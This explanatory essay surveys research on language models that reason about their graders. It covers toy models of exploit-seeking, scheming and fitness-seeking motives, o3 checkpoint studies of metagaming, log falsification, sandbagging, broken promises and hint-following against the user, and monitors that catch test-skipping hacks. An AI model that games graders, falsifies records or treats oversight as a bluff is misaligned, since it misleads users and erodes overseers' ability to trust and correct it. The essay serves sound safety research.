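Exploit-seeking quadruples, peaks when $g$ is a little above 0.7, and then falls, even though no exploit ever succeeds. It grows because it arises from thinking about the grader, a habit that does raise the score. When the model thinks about its grader in 95% of attempts, exploit-seeking is still twice as common as at the start.

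Exploits are more common when 72% of attempts mention the grader than when 10% do, so a researcher who only counted exploits might conclude that the grader had been rewarding them. Dividing by the number of attempts that mention the grader would correct this, because the share of those attempts that contain exploits falls from 5% to 2.8%. The early rise in exploits doesn't depend much on the equal learning rates, since the model would have to learn about exploitation nearly six times as fast as it learns to think about the grader to prevent it.

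### When some exploits succeed

Real graders have flaws, so now let exploits score 1 on a share $q$ of the tasks and 0 on the rest. A model that can't tell flawed tasks from sound ones earns $q$ on average from exploiting and 0.8 from requirement-seeking. The gradient for exploitation becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = g \cdot e(1-e)(q - 0.8)$$

Training pushes this model toward exploits only if more than 80% of the tasks are flawed.

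The result is very different for a model that can recognize flawed tasks, because it can learn one value of $e$ for them and another for sound tasks. Exploits score 0.2 higher than requirement-seeking on flawed tasks and 0.8 lower on sound ones, so with enough training the model exploits every flawed task and no others, however small $q$ is. If 5% of tasks are flawed, its average score rises only from 0.80 to 0.81, so the pressure toward exploits is weak, but nothing opposes it.

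Repairing most of the flawed tests would therefore reduce the number of exploits without making such a model less likely to exploit the flaws that remain. Recognizing flawed tests also takes much the same skill as learning from good ones. A model that reads the tests for `median` closely enough to infer the convention for even-length lists will also notice that they contain only one such list.

These figures assume that honest work still earns 0.8 on flawed tasks. But some flawed tests reject correct solutions, for example because of a typo in the expected output. If honest work scores 0 on every flawed task, its average falls to $0.8(1-q)$, and even a model that can't tell flawed tasks from sound ones earns more by exploiting once $q$ exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. For a model that can tell them apart, the advantage of exploiting a flawed task grows from 0.2 to 1, so a test that rejects correct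 work encourages exploitation more than one that is only easy to fool.

### Where the first thoughts about the grader come from

If $g$ starts at exactly zero in the two-decision model, it stays there, because training can't strengthen reasoning that never occurs. AI alignment researcher Alex Turner relied on this fact in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* to argue against expecting trained agents to pursue reward. At the time, many people assumed that an agent trained on reward would come to want reward more or less by definition.

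Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it and doesn't by itself create thoughts about reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts trash in a can. The agent is presumably processing information about trash and cans when it is rewarded, so training strengthens that processing. The agent may later work out what the button does, but training has never strengthened plans to get the button pressed, so the agent has no particular reason to start making them. Turner adds that if the room were blue, nobody would expect the agent to start putting trash away in order to have blue walls.

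Turner argued, against others, that selecting for high reward doesn't have to produce agents that aim at reward. Turner's example was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, though most human choices don't aim at that. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching the one red object in a maze, training selects equally for reaching red objects.

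One reply was that reward and task completion do differ, because no real grader is perfect. An agent that understands its situation well and picks whatever it expects to be rewarded will therefore outscore an agent that just tries to complete the task. Training should then gradually favor the reward-driven agent, just as it favors exploits on flawed tasks in the calculation above. Turner answered that agents don't try everything. A person doesn't become addicted to an extremely rewarding drug if they never take it. This is a good answer for behavior that an agent never samples, but it is less convincing for a language model that makes sixteen attempts at each of several hundred thousand problems.

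The claim that early agents have no thoughts about reward is also weaker for language models, which learn a great deal about reward, graders and training from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner (2025), in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, says he had not fully appreciated this when he wrote the original essay. He no longer endorses the argument that thoughts about reward would arise too late for training to reinforce them, and he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022.

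Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a *reward optimizer*, an agent that would reliably choose reward over completing the task if it could have only one. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead a Claude model in stages to modify its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

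Hard-coding the answers to unit tests doesn't count against Turner's prediction, because he classes it as specification gaming, an unintended way of appearing to solve the task. One commenter replied that models like OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task", but that their version of solving it is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and can include tampering with test code. The commenter didn't think o3 would seize its reward signal if it could, but expected that a stronger version of this tendency could make training unsafe for similar reasons.

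Another commenter described a model that had to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Someone replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera pointed at a scene, so overwriting it is also specification gaming. Turner's distinction is about what a model ultimately values, so it doesn't separate requirement-seeking from exploit-seeking.

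### Guessing the purpose of the test

In psychology, *demand characteristics* are cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and adjust their behavior to suit. A language model has read about reward models, rubrics and safety evaluations during pretraining, and its training tasks often look like the ones it has read about. It may therefore reason about what the evaluators want, much as a psychology student might in a professor's study. If this reasoning raises the score, training makes it more common.

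This account doesn't require the model to have a hidden goal or a desire for reward. Reasoning about the grader increased during OpenAI's training of o3, which fits this account but would also fit others. A better test would be to remove the cues that a task is an evaluation. A model that reasons about evaluators only because of those cues should do so less in an unfamiliar setting, or after a credible message that nobody is grading it, while a model protecting a hidden goal might continue to act on that goal. If the account is right, reasoning about the grader should also increase as models learn more about how AI training works, even if they become no more goal-directed.

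According to the same argument, a model gains nothing from thinking about a rubric that rewards exactly the intended behavior, because it would produce the same output by just doing the task. The model does gain when, for instance, the rubric rewards a confident tone instead of a correct answer, or the grader can't distinguish competence from the appearance of it. It can also gain when criteria conflict, because it can choose the weights that suit it.

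This is right about exploits but doesn't cover requirement-seeking. Even if the hidden tests for `median` perfectly matched what the user wanted, a model that considered what the tests would check could still do better than one that didn't, because the request was incomplete and didn't mention even-length lists.

The two-decision model gives a way to compare the remedies. If the developer makes the tests perfect but leaves the request vague, exploits always fail and thinking about the grader still raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8. If the developer completes the request, a model that ignores the grader can also score 0.8, and the gradient for thinking about the grader becomes

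$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = g(1-g)\big(0.8(1-e) - 0.8\big) = -0.8\,e\,g(1-g)$$

If the model sometimes tries exploits and they all fail, rewarding outcomes makes reasoning about the grader less common. Better tests make exploits less likely to earn reward, while clearer requests remove the need to think about tests to work out what the task requires. Developers who do only one of these should expect reasoning about the grader to persist, either to interpret unclear requests or to exploit weak tests.

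### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Thinking about a grader is useful on many kinds of task. Alexander Meinke's toy model in *Physics of RL* examines whether this helps reward-seeking to win out over skills that work only on particular tasks. For one environment (a set of similar training tasks), let $p$ be the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking reasoning, $s$ the average reward when it does, and $\ell$ the average reward when it doesn't. Meinke calls $\ell$ the *local skill*. The expected reward is

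$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

and reward-seeking has a positive *skill gap* if $s$ is greater than $\ell$. Unlike the fixed scores in the two-decision model, both kinds of skill improve with practice. If $z$, $x$ and $y$ are the logits of $p$, $s$ and $\ell$, following the gradient of $R$ changes them at the rates

$$\dot z = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(s-\ell)$$

$$\dot x = \alpha_x\,p\,s(1-s)$$

$$\dot y = \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

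The constants $\alpha$ are *learnabilities*, which set how quickly each quantity can change. The equation for $z$ has the same form as the one for thinking about the grader in the two-decision model. The factors $p$ and $1-p$ in the equations for the two skills mean that a model gets better at whichever way of working it uses.

This puts a rare pattern at a disadvantage. With $p = 0.01$, $s = 0.6$, $\ell = 0.4$ and equal learnabilities, reward-seeking is better by 0.2. But its logit $z$ grows at a rate of only about 0.002, while the logit of the local skill grows at about 0.24, roughly 120 times as fast. When the local skill reaches 0.6 and reward-seeking no longer has an advantage, reward-seeking is still at about 1%.

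Reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it starts with a large lead in skill and the local skill improves slowly, or if it starts with no lead but improves fast enough to overtake the local skill.

With many environments, the rate of learning also depends on *transfer*, the extent to which an update in one environment carries over to others. In the simplest case, all $N$ environments are alike, and a fraction $c$ of each one's update carries over to every other. This multiplies the rate of learning by $1 + (N-1)c$. If $c$ is 0.1 for reward-seeking, a thousand environments speed up its growth about a hundredfold. If local skills don't transfer at all, their rate stays the same, and reward-seeking nearly makes up for its disadvantage in the example.

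Meinke therefore expects more varied training to make reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes to become dominant, and the relation is close to a straight line on log-log axes. He also simulated up to 10,000 different environments, with more transfer between similar ones. The pattern was much the same, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than direct skills. Meinke adjusted the scale separately for each arrangement of environments, so only the slopes mean much, not the actual numbers of environments.

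The toy model sorts every attempt into one of two classes, adds up transfer linearly and lets either approach reach a perfect score. It also assumes that skills learned without reward-seeking don't help a model when it seeks reward. Meinke calls this assumption "probably pretty unrealistic". For example, a model that has correctly guessed what the tests for `median` expect still has to know how to sort a list. If reward-seekers could draw on those skills, he notes, the model would settle on reward-seeking more easily.

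Commenters gave two reasons why training might not strengthen reasoning about reward. Such reasoning may take resources that the equations leave out. And if it adds little to what the local skill already achieves, training could do better by improving the local skill directly. The commenter who suggested this also saw a case for the opposite result, since one general habit might take fewer resources than a separate skill for every environment.

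The other objection is that wide transfer isn't special to reward-seeking. Arithmetic, reading a specification carefully, and reproducing a bug before fixing it are also useful in many environments. This seems to me the more serious objection, because Meinke's clearest result compares a habit that transfers well with skills that hardly transfer at all. Varied training would also strengthen general skills, and the toy model assumes, without evidence, that reward-seeking has an advantage over them.

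Even if Meinke is right about reward-seeking, his $p$ covers both requirement-seeking and exploit-seeking. Considering what the tests will check helps on nearly any coding task, but an object that compares equal to everything works only in certain languages and with certain tests. Varied training might therefore favor requirement-seeking over any particular trick, though a general habit of looking for weak tests could transfer as widely as requirement-seeking.

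Meinke proposes testing the theory on models built for the purpose. Researchers would choose environments where reward-seeking helps, fine-tune a model to do it often enough to study, and then train the model on one environment at a time. They could then check whether reward-seeking grows along the predicted curve and how much it transfers to environments not used in training. Training on several environments at once should reduce the initial fine-tuning needed for reward-seeking to become dominant.

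### Different motives with the same score

The *behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen restates in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, applies the same reasoning to a model's motives. It follows a chain of causes from a motive to the actions it produces, the reward they earn, and the influence the motive then has on the deployed model. A motive is *fit* if acting on it leads training and selection to preserve it. Mallen describes three families of motives that could all be about as fit as possible:

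- *Fitness-seekers* aim at being selected, or at something just before that in the chain, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that selection would let them achieve later, such as a long-term goal of their own.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower drives that together earn as much as the others.

All three could write the same `median` function. A fitness-seeker would do it because hidden tests probably include other even-length lists, a schemer because it wants to be deployed, and a kludge out of a habit of handling edge cases. Since all of them pass, which one emerges depends on what Mallen calls *implicit priors*, meaning whatever makes some motives easier to learn or keep than others. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations. Schemers may be at a disadvantage because their reasoning about why reward serves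 a further goal isn't needed to earn the reward, and might weaken from lack of use.

Geodesic found a similar result when it simulated hidden motives. It gave a model one motive that served the task and another that only appeared to in training. Both had equal success rates, and Geodesic varied how common each was at the start. The training performance curves were identical in all the runs, and the motive that started out more common took over. Equal success rates may be unusual, though. Geodesic points out that a scheming motive that is occasionally exposed would score slightly lower, and could lose even if it started out more common.

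Fine differences between motives can also depend on how an algorithm assigns credit. In basic reinforcement learning, the update to an action at time $t$ depends on its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an attempt. Mallen argues that in this case, a model that cares about the return on each action behaves exactly like one that cares about reward for the whole attempt. Many algorithms also limit how far one step can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Once a score is high enough to reach that limit, a higher one brings no further reinforcement, so the motive that training favors most isn't always the one with the highest expected score.

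Mallen doesn't count a rote habit of hard-coding answers to faulty tests as fitness-seeking, and considers it less dangerous because it depends more on familiar circumstances. He also says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will emerge. If they do, training against the visible signs of fitness-seeking could leave models with motives that are harder to notice, because it selects for motives that produce no such signs.

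One of Mallen's examples combines the two kinds of reasoning. He imagines an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant and tries to follow instructions as the user intended, but has learned in training that users want whatever gets rewarded. Given a faulty test for `median`, it would return the wrong value and sincerely believe it had worked out the requirement. Mallen suggests that such a model might behave better if someone convinced it that the user didn't want what the grader rewards, whereas a model that pursued only the reward would have no reason to change.

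## What changed over OpenAI's o3 training run

Three studies trace reasoning about graders through the training of OpenAI's o3, a production model. During one stretch of that training, before any safety training, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities. The company saved *checkpoints*, copies of the network at different points, and researchers later compared early ones with late ones.

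Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming became more common over this stretch of training, both on hard engineering problems that OpenAI uses internally to measure capability and on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will lie, falsify records or hide its abilities when given the opportunity. A monitor model read the chains of thought and flagged reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario.

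The researchers also tracked a narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model writes that it may be in a test of its alignment. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment evaluations and stayed at zero on the engineering problems. The training included no alignment environments, so it can't have directly rewarded the model for spotting such tests. The model apparently became more inclined to think about tests, but it didn't get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when the researchers asked it to.

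In Log Falsification, an agent has to record values above a permitted threshold and may falsify them to avoid a penalty. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily in this environment while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the rise there probably didn't happen just because the model wrote more and had more chances to mention a grader.

The incentives in a task made a large difference. In Sandbagging QA, named for doing badly on purpose, the prompt tells the model that it is being evaluated and that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased a lot over training in this version, but not in a second version where a score *below* the threshold blocks deployment. Both prompts mention an evaluation, so the mention alone can't explain the increase. In the second version, answering correctly is also the way to get deployed,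 so the model has little to work out. This fits the idea that models think about a grader when they can't tell from the task itself what the grader rewards, though the demand-characteristics account would predict something similar.

Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training. Later checkpoints used them more often, and increasingly to refer to some overseer or scoring system outside the scenario. Late checkpoints also more often searched their working environment for a grader.

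### Very little successful hacking

Over the same period, OpenAI observed a consistently very low rate of successful reward hacking across all its training environments. Rewards for successful hacks are therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of the increase in metagaming. This fits the two-decision model in the previous section.

So reasoning about graders can become much more common with almost no successful exploitation. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to reinforce requirement-seeking reasoning, but it doesn't show that this was the kind that grew in o3. The monitor counted all metagaming together, whether the model was thinking about what hidden tests require or whether they would catch a workaround. The low exploitation figure also includes only hacks that worked and that OpenAI noticed. In the two-decision model, such a count would have stayed at zero even while failed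 exploits quadrupled.

In one alignment evaluation, the model fills in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets in a later deployment, then must give a copy to a safety board that can refuse those powers. The model gave the board false copies at a high rate throughout the run, with no significant net change, while its reasoning about oversight increased. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign that the model had adopted the villainous persona that other researchers have seen in models that learned to hack. They also ran some of the evaluations from that earlier work and found no misaligned answers.

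To find out which kind of reasoning became more common, OpenAI would have to sort the flagged samples at each checkpoint by what the model was trying to learn about the grader.

### What changed before release

o3 went through further training, including safety training, between the late checkpoint and its release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the checkpoint with the released model on several alignment evaluations and got very different results. In the Impossible Coding Task, an agent gets a software problem with no solution and may falsely claim to have solved it.

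| Evaluation | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations for the drop in Log Falsification. The model may have learned to behave well for the reasons its developers intended, or it may have learned to stop writing down its metagaming. They were still working on a way to tell these explanations apart. The model's behavior did change, since it almost stopped falsifying records.

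The released model wrote plenty of metagaming in the other two rows, which counts against the idea that o3 had learned to hide it everywhere. The model could still have learned to hide it on tasks that resemble its safety training.

They also describe how metagaming could last through safety training. Suppose a model lies in a training task because it expects the grader to reward completing the task, but the grader penalizes the lie. The model could learn to care about honesty, or it could make a smaller adjustment and learn only that this grader rewards honesty. Either change would raise its score. In a brief experiment, OpenAI gave safety-trained models more capability training, and their reasoning about the reward process increased again.

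Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. The reviewers checked only cases that a monitor had flagged, so these figures leave out anything the monitor missed.

### A hint that contradicts the user

The alignment evaluations are elaborate stories, and the late checkpoint wrote long, tangled reasoning about them. The model often identified an alignment test correctly, went on reasoning at length, and then chose the misaligned action. This did not fit the researchers' first assumption, that it was trying to find out whether a scenario was real or a test of its alignment. Its reasoning seemed to focus on the grader instead. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test,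 which the researchers wanted so that they could change one detail at a time, without a story that the model might doubt was real.

In this study, the user asks for an even number, and a hint in a stray field of the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn the reward. The parities were reversed in the example from Højmark and colleagues in which the model returned 4. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind that example, explains that the grader always rewards the parity the user did not ask for.

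The researchers renamed the field to test whether the late checkpoint would act on any conspicuous clue. When they called it "score" or "grade", the model followed the hint more and more often as training went on. There was no such increase with "cost" or "loss", which are normally minimized. They also reworded the instructions, which changed the rates a lot, but under every wording the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, after decoding it character by character in its reasoning.

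The model may have taken the hint as a correction from whoever wrote the prompt, which would be requirement-seeking reasoning with a wrong conclusion. To test this, the researchers added a statement that following the hint would be misaligned, and then increasingly emphatic statements that they didn't want the model to follow it. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time. It also did so in some runs when the prompt said an audit was nearly certain, or promised that a human would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the user's instructions. In several of these runs, the model decided that the threat was a bluff because nobody could review so much data.

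A model using the hint only to learn the requirement would have no reason to use it once the prompt had ruled it out. The researchers warn, though, that the model considers nearly every possible reading of the prompt several times, rather than simply believing each added sentence. The measured rate reflects which reading it leans toward, so the change between checkpoints is more informative than the rate under any single wording.

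In the comments on the study, one reader argued that the test gives at least some evidence about motive. A scheming model with long-term plans would avoid such an obvious trap, so a model that falls into it probably just wants reward in the current episode. One of the researchers disagreed, noting that the late checkpoint had been through capability training only and had never been penalized for grabbing at reward. A model with a long-term goal could do the same out of habit, or because it judged, probably correctly, that nobody would retrain it over a toy problem. The researcher's objection seems right, and it matches Mallen's point that very different motives can produce the same behavior in training.

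The same researcher was confident that when the released o3 ignored the hint, it often did so because it suspected an alignment test. Its chain of thought was explicit about this, but the team had not yet run an experiment to check whether the suspicion caused o3 to ignore the hint.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A weakness of putting a hint in the prompt is that a capable model may recognize the conflict as a test and give the answer it thinks the evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues show a model reasoning that it should side with users because graders will reward it for doing so. Its answer would look like loyalty to the user, even though the model chose it for the grader's reward.

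They instead change what the model believes before it sees the task. In *synthetic document finetuning*, or SDF, a language model writes thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages as though some invented fact were true, and the researchers train the tested model to predict this text. Here the invented facts are about what different parties prefer: in some documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to code with double quotes, while in others, OpenAI's leadership insists on single quotes. The documents never describe a model acting on these preferences, because the tested model might then just imitate it.

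The first version of the method gave the model information about only one party, and this version failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law requiring list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it used list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that a grader rewards double quotes may infer that users like them. A model that learns the requirement from a `median` test makes the same kind of inference.

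The contrastive version closes off this inference by giving the two parties opposite preferences. The researchers train two copies of the same model. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$ prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. The second copy's documents reverse this. If $R$ is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature, the *grader gap* is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

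Suppose the first copy believes the grader prefers double quotes and uses them in 70% of its programs, while the second believes the grader prefers single quotes and uses double quotes in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. If the model had followed the other party to the same degree, the figures would be reversed and the gap would be −30. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, however often it used double quotes to begin with.

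Percentage points are misleading when a habit is already very strong. If the two copies used double quotes in 98% and 90% of programs, the gap would be only 8 points, because the first copy has almost no room to go higher. The paper therefore mostly reports the difference in *log-odds*:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates of the two copies, slightly adjusted so that 0% and 100% don't produce infinite values. $\Delta_f$ is about 1.25 in the first example and 1.69 in the second, so the second shift is larger on this scale.

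### The trend across checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of the o3 run. They used three coding style choices: list comprehensions or loops, double or single quotes, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The four parties were the grader, OpenAI's leadership, users of language models, and the invented European law, which served as a control. With six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies. The team then scored the copies' coding style on 14 evaluations.

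On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint against each of the other parties. The estimated probability that it had grown rounded to 1.000 in all three comparisons. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, although the model's preference for users over the European law probably grew a little. This suggests that the model hadn't just become more obedient to whatever it read about any party.

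The size of the increase depended on the task, and the researchers don't know why. The increase was clear on short Python problems. On longer programming exercises, the probability of an increase was only between 0.60 and 0.81, and on a set of ethical dilemmas the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

A more serious complication is that late checkpoints mention the synthetic documents more often, even in reasoning of equal length. They might side with the grader more often just because they remember more of the documents. The researchers repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model recalled a preference correctly and confused none, and the gap still grew. But on each of ten evaluations, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples, so the check rests on little data. The researchers also found that the trend didn't depend on the log-odds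 scale or on how long the model reasoned.

### Keeping a promise if the grader wants it

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tried the method on honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to complete a coding task with a restricted editing tool, which it could access only by promising its supervisor never to use it.

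| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing, probably because it already assumed this. Teaching it the opposite belief changed its behavior, and it then kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did. This copy is Meinke's well-behaved reward-seeker. A developer who tested only this copy would find that the model had become more honest over training, but its honesty depended on a belief about the grader that a few thousand documents could reverse.

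In Log Falsification, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one, so the result isn't specific to one story. But both evaluations resemble situations in the documents, which makes it easier for a model to apply what it has read. Both beliefs also made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than it did before finetuning. The researchers suspect that thousands of pages about honesty make any model think about honesty more. This would affect both copies, so it would change their individual rates more than the gap between them.

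### Checking the method on known reward hackers

Because nobody knows o3's true tendencies in advance, Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models whose tendencies they did know. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each copy clearly favored the party it had learned to please. On the three other evaluations, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader instead. The original model also leaned toward the grader, and training had moved the copy toward users on all four evaluations.

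Models trained by Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with flawed unit tests, and both had learned to pass by changing the test files. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for list comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The larger increase in gpt-oss-120b is consistent with Redwood's earlier observation that it learned to reward hack more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

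The synthetic documents contain nothing about editing tests, so training that rewarded one kind of cheating evidently made these models more attentive to a grader's preferences in general. But a large gap doesn't prove that a model hacks, since the late o3 checkpoint had one after a run with very little observed hacking.

The method has other limits. The team needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, so if a new model showed no gap, the cause could be a poor setup. Finetuning may change more than the intended belief. Most figures come from a single finetuned copy for each condition, although five repetitions of one setting on a smaller model stayed within 6 points of each other. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence about training comes from one run of one model family. A more capable model might also notice that its beliefs were implanted, though the team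 found no sample that expressed this suspicion among about 21,000 from the o3 checkpoints.

### When the conflict is in the prompt

The same paper includes a version of the experiment that states the opposing preferences in the prompt and requires no finetuning, but this version doesn't show the same trend. Both checkpoints leaned toward the grader in nearly every condition, but the lean did not grow from the early one to the late one, and in many comparisons it shrank. Five further tests with the relevant information in the prompt showed no consistent trend. Metagaming increased on these tasks, while explicit plans to satisfy the grader and actions that served it stayed about as common on most of them.

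Højmark and colleagues conclude that the prompt version can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints. One reason is that the late checkpoint reasons more about being tested. It also responds less to any instructions in its prompt, which would shrink its gaps. But part of their argument is that the prompt version fails to show an increase that they expected from theory and had measured with finetuning, and that increase is what is in dispute. The prompt version had also passed its validation test by correctly identifying preferences that the researchers had planted by instruction.

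The disagreement weakens the evidence for a steady rise in reward-seeking but doesn't remove it. The toy environment also puts the conflict in the prompt, and it showed a rise, so putting the conflict there doesn't always hide the trend. The evidence is clearer that both checkpoints sometimes side with the grader. On the paper's own reward-seeking tests, they reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

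### Siding with the grader on a finished task

In the style experiments, the late checkpoint often behaves like a model that writes a compact `median` function to score well with its grader, even though the user asked for a plain loop. Few people would call this reward hacking, since the code can be correct and exploit no flaw. But the model isn't using the grader to learn what users want, because it has already learned from the documents that they want the opposite of what the grader rewards.

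In the toy environment, a model that follows the grader instead of the user fails the task, because the user asked only for the number's parity. The label "exploit-seeking" fits that case. The model's reasoning could be the same in both cases, with the harm depending only on what the grader rewards. A developer who searched for special cases and altered tests would find nothing wrong with the `median` function and would not learn how the same model behaves when the grader rewards breaking a promise.

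The style experiments in particular leave open whether the o3 checkpoints were requirement-seeking. When the checkpoints mentioned the synthetic documents in their reasoning, they nearly always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever the other party's. A model that remembers only the grader's preference may be requirement-seeking if it treats that preference as the best available evidence of what everyone likes. When asked directly, though, the checkpoints could usually name both preferences. The toy environment avoids this problem because the prompt includes the user's request. At least one transcript from the promise experiment also avoids it, because the model recalled that the leadership would count a broken promise as a failure and broke the promise anyway.

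Reasoning about graders therefore spread during the o3 run with little hacking, but requirement-seeking did not spread alone. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the grader gap during training, since a sudden rise could show, while hacks are still rare, that a grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend. They haven't yet tested whether the gap would rise early enough to be useful.

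## Telling the two apart in written reasoning

Sorting the flagged samples from the o3 run by purpose would require a labeling scheme for *traces* (individual chains of thought). A simple scheme for the `median` task needs four labels. The traces below are invented. The one visible test with an even-length list is still `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2`.

| Label | What the trace contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
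| Mention | Notes that there are tests | "There's a test file. I'll write the function first and then run it." |
| Rule | Infers a requirement from the tests | "The test wants 2 and the mean is 2.5, so even lists should return the lower middle value." |
| Aim | States the goal of passing | "I need the even-list test to pass before I submit." |
| Bypass | Plans to pass without the rule | "Only one even list is tested. I'll return 2 for that one and the mean for the rest." |

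"Rule" marks reasoning that looks for the task's requirements, and "bypass" marks reasoning that looks for an exploit. "Mention" and "aim" fit both kinds. Nearly everyone who writes code wants the tests to pass, so a monitor that flagged every trace containing an "aim" would flag a lot of honest work.

Some traces fit two labels. Suppose the model writes, "The test needs 2 but the mean is 2.5. Wrapping it in `int()` gives 2. Done." In Python, `int()` drops the fraction. One reader could label this "rule", since the model may have concluded that the user wants the mean rounded down. Another could label it "bypass", since the model may have written the same code only because it was the first thing that turned 2.5 into 2, regardless of what the user wanted.

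A labeler also needs to know the task, because the "rule" example would override the user if the specification asked for the mean.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that makes a similar distinction between metagaming and *oversight gaming*, in which the model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what the evaluation is meant to measure. OpenAI gives the monitor background notes on each evaluation. In one cybersecurity evaluation, the agent must retrieve a secret string from an authorized target, and a vulnerable server that it isn't allowed to attack serves as bait. The notes explain that knowing a grader checks for the string doesn't count as noticing the bait. OpenAI cautions that even with these notes, the monitor's verdict is based on an interpretation of the text and doesn't establish what caused the behavior.

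### What a monitor caught in 2025

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues reported how well GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could monitor a much stronger reasoning model during training. They presented the model's work to GPT-4o as a student's and asked whether the student had edited or skipped the tests, made them pass without the correct functionality, or hard-coded something to pass. GPT-4o wrote a short report and then chose between "hack" and "no hack". The prompt therefore covered only "bypass", not what the student had learned from the tests.

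To measure the monitor, the researchers needed hacks they could identify with certainty, so they used two widespread ones that a simple text search could find: the early exit from the program, and an exception that made the testing framework skip tests. *Recall* is the share of these hacks that a monitor caught, and *precision* is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Monitor | What it read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision, approximate |
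|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning, actions and outputs | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

GPT-4o did much better with access to the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, did poorly with the same material, but it often failed to give a verdict, so the long prompt may have been more of a problem for it than the judgment. The precision figures are probably too low. The monitors were looking for hacks of any kind, while the text search recognized only two kinds, so some of the flags counted as wrong must have been right.

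Baker and colleagues also published two cases in which GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, identified the hack but did not flag it. One agent had also written some working code, which seems to be why GPT-4o accepted its work. In the other case, GPT-4o concluded that the agent had skipped tests only for optional features. Mixed cases like these would be common in any attempt to sort reasoning by purpose.

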